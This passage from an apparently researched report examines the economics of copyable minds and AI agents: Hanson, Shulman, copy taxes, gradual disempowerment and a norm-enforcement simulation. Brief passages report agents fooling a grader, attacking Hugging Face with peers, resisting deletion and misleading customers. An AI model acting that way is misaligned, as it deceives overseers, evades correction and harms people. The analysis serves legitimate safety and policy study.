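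For ordinary work this is convincing, because whoever controls the computer can enforce the deal. Hanson also came to rely on much the same productivity gain in *The Age of Em*, where short-lived copies he calls "spurs" do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. Shulman has the better case where courts are weak, as with piracy, secret political action and war, because contracts help much less there.

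Hanson's second objection is that resets throw away what copies learn. Ems who stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no known way to merge the adapted minds into one. The single em that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. For emulations, this is a strong objection to running a whole society from one saved file.

The dispute about scale is harder to settle. Hanson points out that successful species and organisations share values closely in small units and much less in large ones, so a firm is more united than a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of effort. He therefore expects em organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but not to span the world. His evidence is good, but it comes from a past in which no ruler could copy a loyal official. It also mainly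 concerns how large one group can grow, whereas Shulman reaches world scale through treaties between groups. Hanson's post doesn't address Shulman's joint inspection teams, which are the most useful part of the proposal.

Shulman's example about war is less persuasive if there are more than two powers. In the example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but the attacker would lose 90% of its population. Ordinary individuals would refuse to strike, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and rebuild. But growing back tenfold takes more than three doublings, or over three months even at Hanson's speed. Meanwhile, any third power that had stayed out of the war would be ten times stronger relative to the attacker than before.

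### Whether the workers would still be people

Hanson infers from how people behave now that ems would marry, pray and make friends, though they may work twelve hours a day. Caplan objects that Hanson's own account of selection undermines this inference, because employers who copy a tiny, hand-picked sample would choose the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In his review of Hanson's book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expected employers to go further and use drugs and edits to remove sexual desire and stray thoughts, until ems were little more than machine parts.

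In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that these supposed distractions are productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the benefit doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems, and office friendships help people get things done. He told Caplan that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them as people.

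That is a fair description of the first ems, which nobody could redesign. It fits later ones less well, because employers could try an edit on thousands of copies and keep whatever worked. Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that rerunning experiments from identical starting points could make values evolve faster.

Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't use pain, given that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb under threat of execution. Hanson answers that threats work for routine physical labour but not for creative work, and that nobody motivates the world's few hundred most productive people by torture. His general point seems right, but ems who do dull jobs would still have little protection.

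The underlying dispute is about whether ems would be owned. Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority would effectively be slaves, because most people wouldn't regard them as human and the law would reflect that. Hanson surveyed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and found no good reason to expect this. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that owning workers brings little profit when free workers earn barely more than subsistence wages. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the survey's historical claims simply wrong. The law has so far treated AI systems as Caplan expected it to treat ems, since firms own them and can copy or delete them without anyone's consent.

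The remaining disagreement is about what matters. Alexander sees almost nothing of value in minds that only work, but Hanson points out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. Economics can't settle this, but a funder's answer affects how much they think could be lost, since a world that Alexander would count as a catastrophe might look acceptable to Hanson.

### AI agents arrived first

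Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. He told the podcast host Jim Rutt that he based this partly on asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5–10% of the way to human ability, and at that rate the rest would take two to four centuries. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) named the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence as one of the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book. Events have gone against Hanson, since AI agents were doing skilled work in large numbers by 2026.

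Caplan's criticism makes the book more relevant to AI. If employers would copy only robot-like people, ems and AI would differ little in practice, as Caplan argued in another 2016 post on Econlib. The theory still holds where it assumes only that copying is cheap and that someone profits from it.

| Prediction about ems | What it relies on | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls toward the cost of running a copy | Cheap copies, competing suppliers | Carries over, except where a supplier has no close rival |
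| A few originals do most of the work | Costly training, cheap copying | Carries over, with models as the originals |
| Most copies exist for one short task | Copies that are cheap to start and stop | Already common |
| Resets waste what copies learn | No way to merge brains | Much weaker |
| Copies trust each other and share liability | Shared memories and interests | Uncertain |
| Workers need rest, friends and religion | Human minds | Doesn't carry over |
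| The economy doubles in about a month | Machine labour for every task | Depends on physical work and construction |

The change in learning matters most for the dispute between Hanson and Shulman. A developer can collect records from thousands of agents in different jobs and train the next model on all of them, which is roughly the merging that Hanson thought ems would lack. Agents are also easier to motivate. DeLong's *Rashomon-AI* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who writes that agents will replace employees who are hard to manage and motivate, and will work tirelessly until a job is done. The developer that ran 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem got several of a superorganism's advantages without having to find anyone willing to die for the superorganism.

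But agents can share the same values without being loyal. The agents that tried to fool their grader in OpenAI's evaluation pursued an aim that their developer didn't want. The shutdown scenarios of Tice and colleagues suggest that developers can't assume agents will accept deletion, either. Shulman assumed that employers could screen emulations for loyalty by testing them, but screening AI for loyalty is an unsolved technical problem.

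A more basic doubt is whether today's economics applies at all. Musgrave (2016) notes in a review of the book that all our evidence about human societies comes from the past. Economists also usually assume that buyers and sellers have stable preferences, but in a 2025 paper, which stakiran summarises in Japanese, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh question whether language models do. In one outcome they describe, "mutant" machines multiply and human consumption tends to zero.

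This doubt weakens the wage argument less than most, because that argument assumes only that owners add copies when doing so is profitable and stop when it isn't. It weakens predictions about culture and politics much more. Even the prediction that people will earn no wages has an exception. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that he expects services to stay scarce where customers value having a human involved.

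### What to measure, and which rules would bind

The theory suggests that a funder should track the gap between the price of an agent's work and the cost of its computing. While the gap is wide, owners can afford alignment and may pay for it to protect their reputations. Once the gap closes, even a small alignment cost can decide which systems survive. If suppliers with similar models compete for several years and still charge far more than four times their computing and utility costs, Hanson's wage result doesn't describe the AI market, and the pressure on values is weaker than he supposed.

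Which copies multiply depends on who owns them. Copies that own themselves multiply if they want copies and can pay for them, while those owned by firms multiply if they please their owners. Caplan argued that owners would select ems for docility and that docile ems would pose no serious threat. But an agent can obey its owner and still mislead other people, as the models that El and Zou trained to sell products sometimes did.

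The safety of people's property also depends on how fast copies run. Hanson hopes that ems will leave people's property alone, much as we leave retirees' property alone, because everyone relies on the same laws and banks. Caplan answers that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing that property, the chance is about 40% in each human year. His figure requires about 100 generations a year. If ems run a thousand times faster than people and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope". The same arithmetic applies to fast AI agents, whose owners need institutions that can withstand many more attempts at seizure per year than human institutions face.

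Returns to scale determine how many lineages there are. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per copy is $100,000 when its developer runs 10,000 copies and $100 when it runs ten million. That favours a few very large lineages. Regulators can inspect these more easily, but a fault in any one of them affects more copies.

The theory is less encouraging about rules. Hanson argued in 1994 that without world government or strong agreements, a ban on uploads would only move them to another country. Delay could also make the eventual change more sudden and unequal, because cheaper computers would let the first uploads fill almost every job at once. He preferred to tax copies and compensate the people who lost out, though a tax has a similar weakness if the work can move abroad. Rules should be easiest to enforce when they apply to things that are hard to hide or move, such as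 data centres, power supplies or access to customers, and hardest to enforce when they apply to the files themselves.

Funders can also pay to test the argument about groups. Researchers could make agents built on one model choose between completing their own task and helping other copies succeed, then repeat the test with agents built on different models. If copies favour each other even when nobody rewards it, Shulman's superorganisms are already a concern. If they cooperate only under enforceable agreements, Hanson's contracts look more important. Researchers should repeat both tests after the agents have worked in separate jobs for some time, since Hanson expected local experience to make their values diverge.

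Another complete scenario would be less useful. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan ranked *The Age of Em* at the 99th percentile or higher for its number of forecasts but only the 20th for accuracy, and wished that Hanson had spent more time defending the foundations. General work on the economics of advanced AI is also becoming mainstream. The National Bureau of Economic Research published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in September 2026. A funder concerned with copy-selection can therefore leave much of the work on growth and wages to others, and pay economists to study the values of the agents who buy, sell and copy, which mainstream models usually hold fixed.

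## Competition policy and limits on copying

A competition authority normally tries to push prices down toward costs. If it succeeds in the market for AI agents, it removes the profit that lets developers pay for alignment, so selection becomes stronger. If it lets a few developers keep their prices high, they can afford alignment but may spend the profit on something else, and they also gain power over everyone who depends on their systems.

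Extreme concentration could end in tyranny or stagnation. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a world dictatorship could stop developing without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might help keep it in power, because banning all change is easier than picking out the dangerous changes. Assadi also mentions Hanson's milder worry that a world government with no competitors might decay with age, as firms, legal systems and software all seem to do.

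### How many developers

People who mainly fear selection would want authorities to tolerate a few careful developers, let them cooperate on safety and do little to help newcomers. Those who mainly fear concentration would want them to block mergers, ban exclusive deals and force dominant firms to give rivals access to customers.

A textbook model suggests some middle ground between these positions. Suppose several developers sell identical AI work that costs $2 an hour to provide, and the customer who values it most would pay $10. Each developer chooses how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. One developer's alignment methods reduce its agents' output by 10%, which raises its cost for the same amount of work to $2.22.

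| Number of developers | Price per hour | Sales of the aligned developer compared with each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.74 | 8% lower |
| 5 | $3.37 | 16% lower |
| 10 | $2.75 | 30% lower |
| 20 | $2.39 | 57% lower |
| 36 | $2.22 | No sales |

Going from two developers to five greatly reduces the power of each and hurts the aligned one fairly little, but going from ten to twenty hurts it much more. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and even a small gap in sales can compound if developers reinvest their profits. Still, the model gives an authority some reason to aim for several independent developers instead of one or dozens.

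An authority reviewing a merger would also have to consider which models the firms use. Two firms that build their services on the same model compete on price, but their agents share most of their inherited behaviour. A merger between them would therefore reduce the variation that selection can act on much less than a merger between two developers that train their own models.

Competition authorities have mostly focused on corporate control and access to customers. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. That September, in a case brought by the US Department of Justice, a federal judge barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating WhatsApp terms that shut out rival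 companies' AI chatbots.

None of these cases was about AI systems' values, but the Google and WhatsApp cases could still affect selection, because access to a popular phone or messaging app helps a chatbot spread. Open access lets more kinds of chatbot compete for users, which helps honest ones only if users can recognise honesty. An authority that made access depend on passing an honesty test would reward honesty directly.

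Antitrust law can also hinder safety. If rival developers agree to delay new models until they pass a safety test, the law may treat the agreement as a cartel because it restricts output. An exemption would let them all accept the same alignment costs, so that none loses business to another member by doing so. Developers outside the agreement would avoid those costs and could eventually catch up. Members might also use their meetings to fix prices. A safer exemption would cover only published safety tests, exclude any discussion of prices or capacity, and expire after a few years.

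### When the market can't see what it is buying

Even in a perfectly competitive market with rational buyers, prices can reward the wrong systems. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows this with a model in which AI controls the production of more AI.

Each machine in the model is one unit of hardware and the software that runs it. Its owner decides how much electricity it gets from a fixed total supply. The software divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines, which carry exact copies of the software. Production uses up the machine's hardware, so the best software makes one replacement and turns everything else into goods. Self-promoting software makes more than one copy.

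If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for self-promoting machines. Their copies are then worthless, so owners give such machines too little electricity to multiply, and the efficient economy can be stable. But if every type of machine sold for the same price, self-promoting ones would spread even though buyers could tell them apart.

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. Machines that make extra copies then spread until nobody produces goods for people.

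In the more realistic intermediate case, buyers see a noisy estimate of how many copies the selling firm's machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the noise, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

The proof works by looking at very small amounts of cheating. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to a in either direction. An efficient machine makes one copy, so buyers treat any reading up to 1 + a as normal. Now suppose a machine makes h copies, with h slightly above 1, and buyers scrap all of its copies whenever the reading is too high. The average number of copies that survive is:

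h × G(1 + a − h)

G gives the probability that the error is below a given size. When h is 1, the result is 1, so the machine only replaces itself. As h rises slightly above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion, but buyers catch almost no cheating machines because errors large enough to push the reading over the limit are extremely rare. The result therefore rises above 1, and the cheating machine spreads.

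For example, suppose measurement errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, with their frequency falling to zero at 10%. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1% too many copies only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. They catch a machine that makes 2% too many copies about 2% of the time, which cancels its advantage. If the largest possible error were 1%, the fastest-growing line would take about 14,000 generations to double. Better measurement can therefore greatly delay the spread of machines that make too many copies, even if it never makes the efficient economy stable.

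The theorem also depends on errors becoming gradually less likely as they get larger. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching a machine that made 1% too many copies, and its line would die out. People in the model also cannot rewrite the software, whereas real developers constantly retrain their systems. The zero-consumption outcome is better read as a warning about small, hard-to-detect biases in systems that help build their own successors than as a forecast.

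To prevent such biases from spreading, a regulator would have to measure how much of an AI system's output goes into making or promoting more copies of itself, beyond what it needs to replace itself. Total output wouldn't reveal this, because a self-promoting system produces as much as an efficient one with the same electricity. The regulator might check how often a coding agent builds its own model into customers' products when a cheaper one would do, or uses more computing power than a task needs.

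A regulator could also do better than the buyers in the model by pooling records. If 10,000 copies of the same software each produce a reading with independent errors, the average has about a hundredth of the error of a single reading. But the regulator would have to know which agents run the same software, which is a good argument for a public register of AI agents.

### Changing what it costs to multiply

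A tax on copies would slow selection. Suppose a system spends all its profit on copying itself. If its profit is π, the price of a copy is k and the tax is t, then:

new copies per period = π / (k + t)

A tax equal to the price of a copy halves the growth of every system. In the earlier example of monthly doubling, helpful systems would lose their majority in 11 years instead of five and a half.

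A flat tax on copying slows selection but doesn't change which systems win. To change that, the tax has to depend on how systems behave. If helpful systems earn 10% less than selfish ones, a rebate of 10% of the full cost of a copy, including the tax, lets them multiply as fast as the selfish ones. Inspectors would have to identify which systems qualify for the rebate, so whether it would help depends partly on technical work to make systems' values legible.

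Taxing computing power is easier to enforce, but it can favour bad habits. A tax on tokens would push real agents to skip steps, as the charge for tokens did in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The effect would be weaker than in the simulation because real customers also pay for accuracy. Agents that write out less of their reasoning are also harder to monitor. A tax on each registered copy avoids this problem.

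Liability resembles the version of that market that charged for errors. Suppose a dishonest agent earns its owner an extra $1 an hour by doing $5 an hour of harm to other people. Dishonesty stops being profitable once the owner expects to compensate victims for more than a fifth of the harm. Liability fails when victims don't notice the harm, or when the owner puts each copy in a separate company with no assets. Compulsory insurance for every copy would help with the second problem, and insurers would have a reason to charge less for software with a good record.

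Ownership rules determine who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection favours selfish traits as long as people choose which systems to keep, even in a ruthless market. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. A ban on agents owning property or paying for their own copies would keep people in charge of choosing which systems to keep. The ban would have to require a named person to approve the copying and answer for the results. Otherwise, an agent could run a company that a human owns in name only.

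### Votes and welfare for minds that can copy themselves

Competition policy and limits on copying treat AI systems as property. If some systems are conscious and have interests, the limits also restrict their freedom to reproduce. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen if society gave such minds the same political and welfare rights as people.

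Suppose a country of 100 million people pays each person a basic income of $20,000 a year, and a million digital minds gain the same rights. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, they outnumber the people within seven months and can outvote them on everything, including taxes and property. After ten months there are about a billion digital minds, and an equal share of the same budget is less than $1,800 a year, which a digital mind might live well on but a person probably couldn't.

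Shulman and Bostrom argue that reproductive rights would have to change for digital minds. They test their proposals by imagining humans with the same abilities, since a rule that would be fair for such humans may also be fair for digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how many they made. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or obtain a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the constitution might make each person share one vote with all their duplicates.

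The proposals would affect selection differently. Making copies share votes removes the political reward for copying but leaves the economic one. A deposit slows copying, but it also favours minds with money, so if dishonest minds earn more, they still multiply faster. Equal quotas that nobody can sell come closest to stopping selection, because earnings no longer affect how many copies a mind makes. If owners could sell their quotas, the richest minds would buy them and selection would resume.

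Fairness doesn't require giving all resources to either people or digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. This split would produce almost as much total welfare as giving digital minds everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for people as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer.

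Such a bargain would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumber people. One suggestion is to design a large majority of these minds to want to uphold it and to pass that wish on to their successors. That would require successful technical alignment, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if no AI system ever votes or owns anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems need them. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but that influence would weaken too if nobody needed their work.

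In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their labour. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere, and firms make what its new recipients want.

Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. This limits how much governments can ignore their citizens. The limit is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, because they depend less on their citizens. Similarly, an ideology that harms its followers too much runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

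Competition drives this process, as it does in Hendrycks's argument, because firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can then spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which welcomes their paper, calls all the known options horrible.

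The most important reply for a funder is about timing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that work on AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups is urgent because they may be impossible to stop by the time anyone notices. It argues that gradual disempowerment would instead leave time to learn and respond, with help from much better AI. The essay adds that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

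This is a good reason to put takeover first, but it assumes that people will still be able to act once the evidence is clear. Dependence on AI need not mean disempowerment, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to get it back. A government that runs its tax office with AI is still in control if it can replace the system, which it would struggle to do if nobody else knew how to collect taxes.

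Another reply is that people could own shares and live on the returns instead of wages, with aligned AI systems investing for them. That could give people an income, but it would make them more dependent on the state. If the government stopped protecting their investments, they would have no income, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that could slow it down, such as mass movements against AI. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could cause major political conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a gradual, uncontested loss of power less likely. But resistance in one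 country doesn't solve the problem if its rivals carry on, and conflict could itself do serious damage.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, questions whether the outcome would be bad. He points out that the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence and that few people regret this loss. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because power passed to other people and the economy could still use the aristocrats' grandchildren as workers. Barnett's view is easier to accept if AI systems are conscious and have good lives, which nobody can yet establish.

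*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. But revenue from AI would let a government stop depending on its citizens' work. Acting early may still help. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A law that pays the revenue directly to citizens would be safer than one that leaves it with the government, provided citizens can still defend the law.

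### What an economics programme would study

In *Economics and AI Risk*, drafted in August 2023, the economist Charlotte Siegmann sets out a broad programme for this field. The draft covers how to steer technology with subsidies and restrictions, organise AI companies, price computing power, share the benefits of AI and forecast its risks. It also lists technical questions that economists could help with, such as how AI agents should behave in conflicts. Its only question on competition policy is how the competitive landscape should be governed, and it proposes no answer.

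Siegmann also suggests a way to evaluate an AI training method. Researchers estimate the probability of each way the finished system might behave and its value to the user and to everyone else, then weigh these estimates against the cost of training. Developers have too little reason to avoid a behaviour that benefits users but harms other people.

To account for copy-selection, the evaluation also needs the number of copies that each behaviour would leave. Suppose a training method produces a self-promoting system in only 1% of training runs, but that system leaves 200 times as many copies as the usual one. An evaluation that counts training runs would rate the method as 99% safe, but if many developers use it, about two thirds of the systems in operation will be self-promoting.

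Economists could start by using existing data to test whether developers spend less on safety after a price war, which would show how much financial slack alignment work needs. They could also give coding agents tasks for which a rival's model is the better choice and record how often each agent recommends its own developer's model. The agenda also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman on how quickly a society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the risks. The same approach could help set a limit on copying that starts low and rises as inspectors gather evidence about each model.

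Enforcement may need the most attention. Siegmann asks how rules on AI could bind states that don't believe in the danger. A study of quotas, taxes or liability should estimate how many copies would move abroad and whether controls on chips or on access to customers would stop them.

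## Coordination mechanisms that hold when agents multiply

A tax or quota on copying needs a government that can enforce it. If AI agents trade across borders, or faster than any regulator can follow, they may have to enforce rules on each other. In norm enforcement, agents refuse to deal with others who break a rule or fail to enforce it. Chassang used the simulated beer farms to test whether norm enforcement can keep a population of agents helping people when the agents that help least expand fastest.

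### The farming game

In every round, each farm plants hops or barley, meets a random partner with the other crop, sees the partner's principles on sharing and trading, and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each farm sends a share s of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close each round, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to start the replacements, each of which inherits its parent's constitution.

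In the mathematical version, every harvest is the same size. The fitness of a type of farm x is the amount it can invest in expansion:

f(x) = (1 − s(x)) × (share of farms that trade with x)

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, turns fitness into growth:

change in μ(x) per unit of time = μ(x) × (f(x) − f̄) / f̄

Here μ(x) is type x's share of the population and f̄ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread, and the others shrink.

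Suppose nearly all farms are simple altruists, which send half their beer to people and trade with anyone. Their fitness is 0.5, while a selfish farm that sends nothing has a fitness of 1. If 1% of farms are selfish, that share doubles in about 70% of an average farm's lifetime.

### Why chains of enforcement unravel

An obvious remedy is a rule against trading with farms that don't share. If selfish farms are rare, this leaves them with almost no partners. But a farm that shares loses nothing if it drops the rule and trades with everyone, because it meets hardly any selfish farms and the others still trade with it. Farms like this can become common by chance, and then selfish farms have partners again.

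A second rule, against trading with farms that lack the first, protects the first rule, but nothing protects the second. Chassang proves that this problem remains however many rules there are. A farm can always drop the last rule without penalty, and once enough farms have done so, they can drop the one before it.

A rule that refers to itself avoids this. Norm enforcers share, and they trade only with farms that share and refuse the same partners as they do, including under this very rule. Any weakening of the rule is then a violation of it. If mutants (farms whose principles have changed) make up a share ε of the population, norm enforcers have a fitness of (1 − s)(1 − ε), while mutants can trade only with each other and have a fitness of at most ε. The mutants therefore die out if:

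ε < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

When norm enforcers send half their beer to people, they can resist mutants that make up as much as a third of the population. If they sent only a tenth, they could resist mutants that make up as much as 47%.

### Repeated mutation

That result assumes one small burst of mutation in a very large population. In a finite population that keeps mutating, chance will eventually push selfish farms past a third of the population. Recovery is harder, because norm enforcers would then have to grow from almost none to two thirds.

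Chassang calculates how likely a single mutant's descendants are to take over a population of N farms:

P(selfish mutant takes over) = 1 / (2 − s)^(N−1)

P(norm enforcer takes over) = ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N−1)

If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of norm enforcers is the probability that a norm-enforcing mutant takes over, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability that a selfish mutant does. This share is always less than (1 − s)^(N−1). With ten farms and half of all beer going to people, a selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts and a norm enforcer about once in 19,700, so the long-run share of norm enforcers is about 0.2%.

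The long-run share of norm enforcers falls as the population grows, but a collapse takes much longer to arrive. With 100 farms, only about one selfish mutation in 270 quadrillion would lead to a takeover, if mutations arrive one at a time. Norm enforcement could therefore last a very long time among many agents whose principles rarely change. The share of norm enforcers also rises when farms send less beer to people. If ten farms sent a tenth of their beer instead of half, the long-run share would be 28%.

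Chassang proposes making the norm conditional. Pragmatic enforcers behave like selfish farms while they are a minority. Once they are a majority, they refuse other types, but they start sharing only when their majority is large enough to do so without falling behind selfish farms. That means at least two thirds if they will eventually share half. Selfish farms therefore never have an advantage over them. Chassang proves that, when mutations are rare, a population with only these two types spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. That is a big improvement on 0.2%, but people might receive nothing the rest of the time.

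### The simulation with language models

To test whether the theory holds for agents that read and rewrite principles in ordinary language, Chassang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model make every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. He ran each constitution ten times, with all farms in a run starting from the same one. The altruist constitution told farms to return at least half their beer to people and avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution also told them to refuse to trade with anyone not committed to returning at least 40%, and the norm-enforcer constitution added that they should refuse partners who weren't selective themselves.

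The pragmatic version was milder than the one in the theory. Its farms returned half their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% of beer on average in the previous round.

Forty farms closed in each round. The model also revised every constitution after each round. For each farm, it had a 25% chance of first rewriting one principle from scratch. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up evolution and save money.

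| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer made | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking matches the theory, but sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions were sending about 6% of their beer to people. The pragmatic farms sent a larger share throughout, but that share was still falling at the end.

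Refusing to trade also reduced production. Norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer to people than simple enforcers did, but they made 17% less, so people received about the same amount. Pragmatic farms refused just as many trades but delivered about 25% more than either. With ten runs each, the evidence for that difference is only moderately strong, though a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking.

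The decline was gradual. A constitution could hold only ten principles and was also a farm's only memory, so commitments to people had to share space with notes about which seeds grew best. There are also many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. Late in the runs, farms still refused many trades even though they shared little. Some of the decline comes from the design of the experiment, since a developer could store an agent's values where the agent can't edit them. This would be a technical contribution to an institutional problem and easy to test in the same simulation.

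### What farms have to see

All of these results assume that farms can observe their partners' principles. Anthropic publishes details of the constitution it writes for its Claude models, but Chassang points out that it is harder to check that a constitution governs every decision. Agents could judge each other by past choices instead, though a selfish agent could then behave well wherever others were watching. The pragmatic version also needs an accurate figure for average sharing, because anyone who could make that figure look low would get pragmatic farms to relax their restrictions.

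Selfishness may also spread without selfish agents copying themselves. In the 2026 evaluation where OpenAI's agents tried to fool their grader, they also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spread methods and goals through a shared message board and, Chassang notes, don't appear to have copied themselves. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it, while another called the activity clearly unethical and refused to take part. Refusing to trade with bad agents does little to stop an idea that good agents pick up by reading. Chassang therefore suggests training agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it.

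### Rivals who can plan

Threats don't change how Chassang's farms behave, because a farm with a bad principle keeps it and ends up with less land. People, firms and states look ahead, so the threat of punishment can deter them, but they can also bluff and break promises. Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war to explain why they sometimes fail to reach deals that would benefit them all.

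Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If both agree that the first state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 48 and 68 is better for both.

The first obstacle is information. If the first state thinks it would win 80% of the time and the second puts its own chances at 60%, they expect 64 and 48 from a war. These total more than the 100 available, so no division satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by revealing their strength, but a country that proved that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack might help its enemy find them. Assadi suggests that cryptography might eventually help through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

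The other obstacle is commitment. Even if both states agree on the 60%, the first will be stronger once it holds 60% of the territory, and nothing prevents it from making new demands. The second state may prefer to fight before that happens.

Cheap copying makes commitment harder because relative strength changes quickly. Suppose two equal blocs sign an agreement. One bloc's AI population doubles every month, and the other's grows 10% more slowly because it serves people. After a year the faster bloc has 70% of the total. The agreement would have to limit growth, or the faster bloc would soon have a reason to renegotiate and the power to insist.

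### Deposits, inspections and clubs

One remedy for the commitment problem is escrow, in which each party gives a deposit to a third party and loses it if it cheats. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to secure environmental treaties this way. If cheating would gain a country $1 billion and inspectors would catch it a quarter of the time, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion. For parties that multiply, a fixed deposit soon becomes too small. A deposit equal to 10% of a party's wealth today would be only about 0.01% after that wealth doubled ten times, so the deposit would have to grow with the party's computing power.

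Somebody also has to hold the deposit, and there may be nobody whom two rival great powers both trust. Cryptographic escrow without a trusted holder already exists, though Assadi notes that its users are mostly criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the design, which is what the winner of the warhead-inspection contest did.

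A club gives its members something valuable and denies it to everyone else. The economist William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs on this principle in 2015, and Chassang compares the farms' trade restrictions to these clubs. Whether outsiders join depends on how big the club already is and what it requires of its members.

Suppose trading with the whole world is worth 30% of a firm's income, and following the club's rule costs 10% of it. If the club bars outsiders from its market but lets members sell anywhere, joining pays only once the club covers a third of the world market. If members must also stop selling to outsiders, joining pays only once the club covers two thirds. The stricter version resembles norm enforcement and is just as hard to start from a minority. A new club should therefore let its members trade freely at first and become stricter as it grows, which is roughly what pragmatic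 enforcers do.

### Bargains between different values

Coordination would be easier if everyone eventually wanted the same things, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably won't. People with very different moral views now agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Better technology will let them pursue their ultimate goals more precisely, and those goals differ. For example, the life with the most pleasure may be undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left, which would be a poor result for someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what matters. AI advisers could correct both sides' factual mistakes without resolving this disagreement.

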